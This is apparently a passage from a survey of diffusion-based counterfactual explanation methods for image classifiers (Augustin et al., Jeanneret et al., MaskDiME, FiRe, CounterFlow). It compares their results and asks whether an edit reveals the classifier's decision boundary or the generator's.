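### Borrowing a direction from a robust network

Augustin and colleagues use an adversarially trained network as a helper because its gradients tend to produce changes that people can recognise. Their program adds noise to the photograph up to step 100 of a 200-step diffusion process, which keeps the rough layout, and then removes the noise under guidance. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished picture and computes two gradients of the confidence in the target class, v from the classifier under study and w from the helper.

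If the angle between v and w is at most 30 degrees, the program follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction at exactly 30 degrees from v that leans towards w:

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖₂ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖₂

Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. If v is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), then u is (0.87, 0.50). A small enough step along u still raises the confidence of the classifier under study, because u is within 90 degrees of v. A second term reduces the picture's ℓ1 distance from the original, which favours changing few pixels.

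Twenty machine-learning researchers compared the new method with two others by judging edits made for a robust ResNet-50, which needs no helper. They saw meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the new method's edits and found 34.7% realistic. For Blended Diffusion, an older method, they saw meaningful features in only 38.7% of edits but found 52.2% realistic, in some cases because the image had barely changed.

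### Attacking through a diffusion filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoid the helper by placing a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Their filter F adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and then removes it. An ordinary adversarial attack then solves:

minimise over x′: L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

Fine adversarial noise that the filter erases cannot lower the loss, so the attack has to make changes that remain after denoising. For photographs of faces, the filter runs five denoising steps, and each of the 50 attack steps requires computing gradients through all five.

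After filtering, the intermediate pictures still contained artefacts that real photographs lack, and denoising could alter a person's hair when the target was a smile. The second stage therefore marks the areas that changed most, redraws only those with the diffusion model, and restores the original everywhere else.

Faces were much easier for the method than ImageNet. In edits between zebras and sorrel horses, it changed a ResNet-50's label to the target only 47% of the time with ℓ1 as the distance, and 81% of the time with ℓ2.

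### Editing only selected areas

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, choose the area to edit during denoising, and choose it again at every step. Starting from a partly noised photograph, their program repeats the following:

1. Measure how strongly each pixel of the current clean estimate affects the classifier's loss for the target class.
2. Select the most influential 5% of pixels for smiles, or 10% for most other tasks, and widen the selection slightly.
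3. Remove some noise inside the selection, guided by the classifier and by two measures of similarity to the original. Outside it, insert the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
4. Estimate the clean picture again, but let only the most influential part of the selection, usually half, differ from the original.

Without the masks, equally strong guidance gave every edited face in one test the target label, but the edits were much less realistic, scoring 15.94 on realism compared with 0.71 with the masks (lower is better).

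Guo and colleagues tested the method on two collections of celebrity faces, on two sets of street scenes in which a classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down, and on three pairs of ImageNet classes:

| Dataset and task | Flip rate | Similarity to original | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 100.0% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 3.29 |
| CelebA, age | 100.0% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 3.33 |
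| CelebA-HQ, smile | 99.4% | 0.94 | 2.51 | 18.1 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 99.6% | 0.88 | 4.43 | 19.4 |
| BDD100K, forward or slow down | 100.0% | 0.99 | 3.19 | 7.85 |
| BDD-OIA, forward or slow down | 100.0% | 0.99 | 5.43 | 23.38 |
| ImageNet, sorrel and zebra | 99.7% | 0.94 | 32.5 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet, Persian and Egyptian cat | 100.0% | 0.87 | 36.2 | 50.1 |
| ImageNet, cougar and cheetah | 100.0% | 0.93 | 37.4 | 46.3 |

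The flip rate is the share of edits that get the target label. Similarity is how closely a network's features for the two images match, using a face-recognition network for faces and a general one for other images. Jeanneret and colleagues found that random pairs of faces score 0.26 on the first measure and 0.43 on the second.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's features between edited and real images, with lower scores being better. Methods that change very little score well, since a set of photographs compared with itself scores zero. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced split FID, which compares edits of one half of the photographs with the untouched other half. The large gap between the two columns for faces suggests that much of the low FID comes from pixels that the method left unchanged. Neither score measures whether people see a smile in the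 edited faces.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changed the procedure so that it refines the image at a single noise level, using a generator that predicts the clean picture in one step, and stops as soon as the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches 85%. It ran about three times as fast as MaskDiME. On CelebA-HQ smiles, early stopping lowered the split FID from 22.9 to 17.9 and left the flip rate at 99.9%. Flip rates this close to 100% are no longer much help in judging which method makes the smaller or more believable edit.

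CounterFlow needs no guidance from the classifier while it edits. Sevellec and colleagues train a network v to carry images from one class to another:

dx/dt = v(x, t, y, y′)

The original label is y, and t runs from 0 at the photograph to 1 at the finished edit. The team pairs each training image with a similar one from the target class and trains v to follow the straight line between them, with an extra loss that is lower when the classifier gives the target label. On CIFAR-10, every edit got the target label, compared with 16% for FastDiME, an earlier diffusion method. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger images.

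### Whose boundary does the edit show?

The final image depends on the classifier, the generator and sometimes a helper. In the two-pixel example, the realism requirement alone determined the counterfactual, (0.3, 0.7). A second classifier that switched to "brighter right" only when the right pixel was brighter by 0.2 would have a different boundary but the same counterfactual. With real networks, the visible change may also come from the generator or helper while the classifier responds to invisible noise mixed in with it.

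The helper can substantially influence the edit. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found that the gradients of the classifier and the helper were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of cases. In those cases the 30-degree rule applies, so half the length of each step lies along a direction that the helper supplies. When Augustin and colleagues narrowed the angle to 15 degrees or less, which cuts that component to about a quarter of the step's length, features of the target class often failed to appear.

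#### One generator, several classifiers

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, kept the same generator and tested it with seven classifiers, including an AlexNet with random weights. They made 92,400 edits, with and without the helper. With the helper, edits between closely related classes got the target label 99% of the time for the trained AlexNet, 95% for ConvNeXt and 90% for Swin. The random network never gave the target label, but the helper still introduced meaningful changes.

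Users can learn nothing about the random network from those pictures, but they would at least discard them because the label did not change. A trained but non-robust network is a harder case because the label does change, and the picture looks like an explanation whether or not the classifier uses the visible feature.

Other results show that the classifier does influence the picture. Edits towards "Granny Smith" for the robust ResNet-50 contained lettering, which has nothing to do with apples. When Augustin and colleagues used the same network as the helper for Swin and ConvNeXt, the edits for those classifiers contained no lettering, so the helper did not simply impose its own features. They also tried three robust helpers, and the edits for a given classifier varied about as much between helpers as between random seeds. This suggests that the choice of helper has little effect, although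 helpers trained on the same photographs may share the same biases.

The generator can contribute as much as a helper. In a *CounterFlow* run without the loss that rewards the target label, 68.9% of the edits still got that label. The classifier had sorted the training images into classes, but it was 94.8% accurate, so sorting them by their true labels would have given nearly the same result. Most of the flips therefore needed only a generator that had learned what the classes look like.

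Sevellec and colleagues also tried other classifiers, training a new generator for each. Removing a processing step from the original classifier lowered its accuracy to 86.3% but left the flip rate at 100% and barely changed the FID. They take this as a sign that the method also works for inaccurate classifiers, but the same result would be expected if the classifier had little effect on the generated image. An adversarially trained classifier changed the results more, lowering the flip rate to 83.5% and making the edits more closely resemble real images of the target class.

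As a third example, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes edits that add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease. When guided by an ordinary classifier, the diffusion model added barely noticeable lesions to healthy eyes but readily removed lesions from diseased ones. The same classifier guided both edits, so much of the removal was probably due to the diffusion model's own tendency to produce healthy eyes. It could have this tendency if most of its training images were healthy.

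#### Removing the helper

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, argue that a robust helper model may obscure what the target classifier contributes. They use no helper and restrict the edit to the area that matters most for the original label. However, their program gives the name of the target class to the diffusion model, which could then draw that class without the classifier's help. To avoid this, Augustin and colleagues had chosen a diffusion model trained without class labels.

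Farid and colleagues use the diffusion model as a filter, keeping the classifier's gradient only where it points roughly the same way as the diffusion model's gradient for the target class. On ImageNet, this lowered the FID for a ResNet-50 from 21.7 to 14.0 and the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. The filter may also hide some of the classifier's faults, because it may remove features that the classifier relies on but the diffusion model does not associate with the class.

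Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. This largely avoids having to work out whether the classifier or the diffusion model is responsible for an edit, but the edits explain the built-in classifier rather than one already in use.

### Checking an edit with real photographs

The most convincing way to tell whether a feature in a counterfactual comes from the classifier or the generator is to test the classifier on unedited photographs that contain the feature. Jeanneret and colleagues did this for a network that detects smiles. Many of the counterfactuals had higher cheekbones and redder cheeks, so they photographed someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling. The network labelled the person as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

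The network's smile prediction should not depend on cheekbones or make-up, and the generator cannot have caused this error. The test used very few photographs, so it shows that the network can make this mistake but not how often it does.

Farid and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and edited them until the network gave the correct label. The edits gave young bald eagles the white heads of adults, which suggested that the network relied on a feature young birds lack. The team then collected 50 photographs from the internet for each of three suspected weaknesses. The network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted wooden spoons and 48% of the closed-toe sandals.

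Without such a check, it is hard to tell whether a bias in the edits comes from the classifier or the diffusion model, since both learned from the same photographs. Edits towards "tench", a fish, often add human hands and faces, because many ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler holding one. Augustin and colleagues found these additions consistently for the robust ResNet-50 but only in some cases for Swin and ConvNeXt, so the classifier seems to affect how strongly the bias appears. Testing a network on photographs of hands without a fish would show directly whether it mistakes them for tench.

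### Where the label changes along the edit

A minimal perturbation like those DeepFool finds ends at the decision boundary, usually at an image that looks the same as the original. A counterfactual moves farther, but in a direction that people can name, such as "higher cheekbones" or "a white head", and look for in other photographs. For the robust ResNet-50, the edits by Augustin and colleagues had an average ℓ2 length of 48, well above the 30 at which the changes designed by Gaziv and colleagues altered most people's answers. The images Augustin and colleagues edited were slightly larger, however.

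Each edit shows one change that is enough to alter the label. A different random seed can produce a different edit, so an edit that leaves a feature unchanged is weak evidence that the classifier does not use that feature.

Finished edits also tend to lie well past the boundary. FiRe stops at 85% confidence, while the boundary between two classes is at 50%. Finding the crossing point requires checking the images in between. Sevellec and colleagues did this and found that the label usually changed early, and the rest of the path mostly made the new class look more plausible. The boundary was therefore closer to the original photograph than the finished edit was.

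If the predicted class changes while people would still give the picture its original label, the path contains a sensitivity failure, even though people and the classifier agree at both ends. Asking people to label the intermediate pictures would show how far apart the human and classifier boundaries are along that path.
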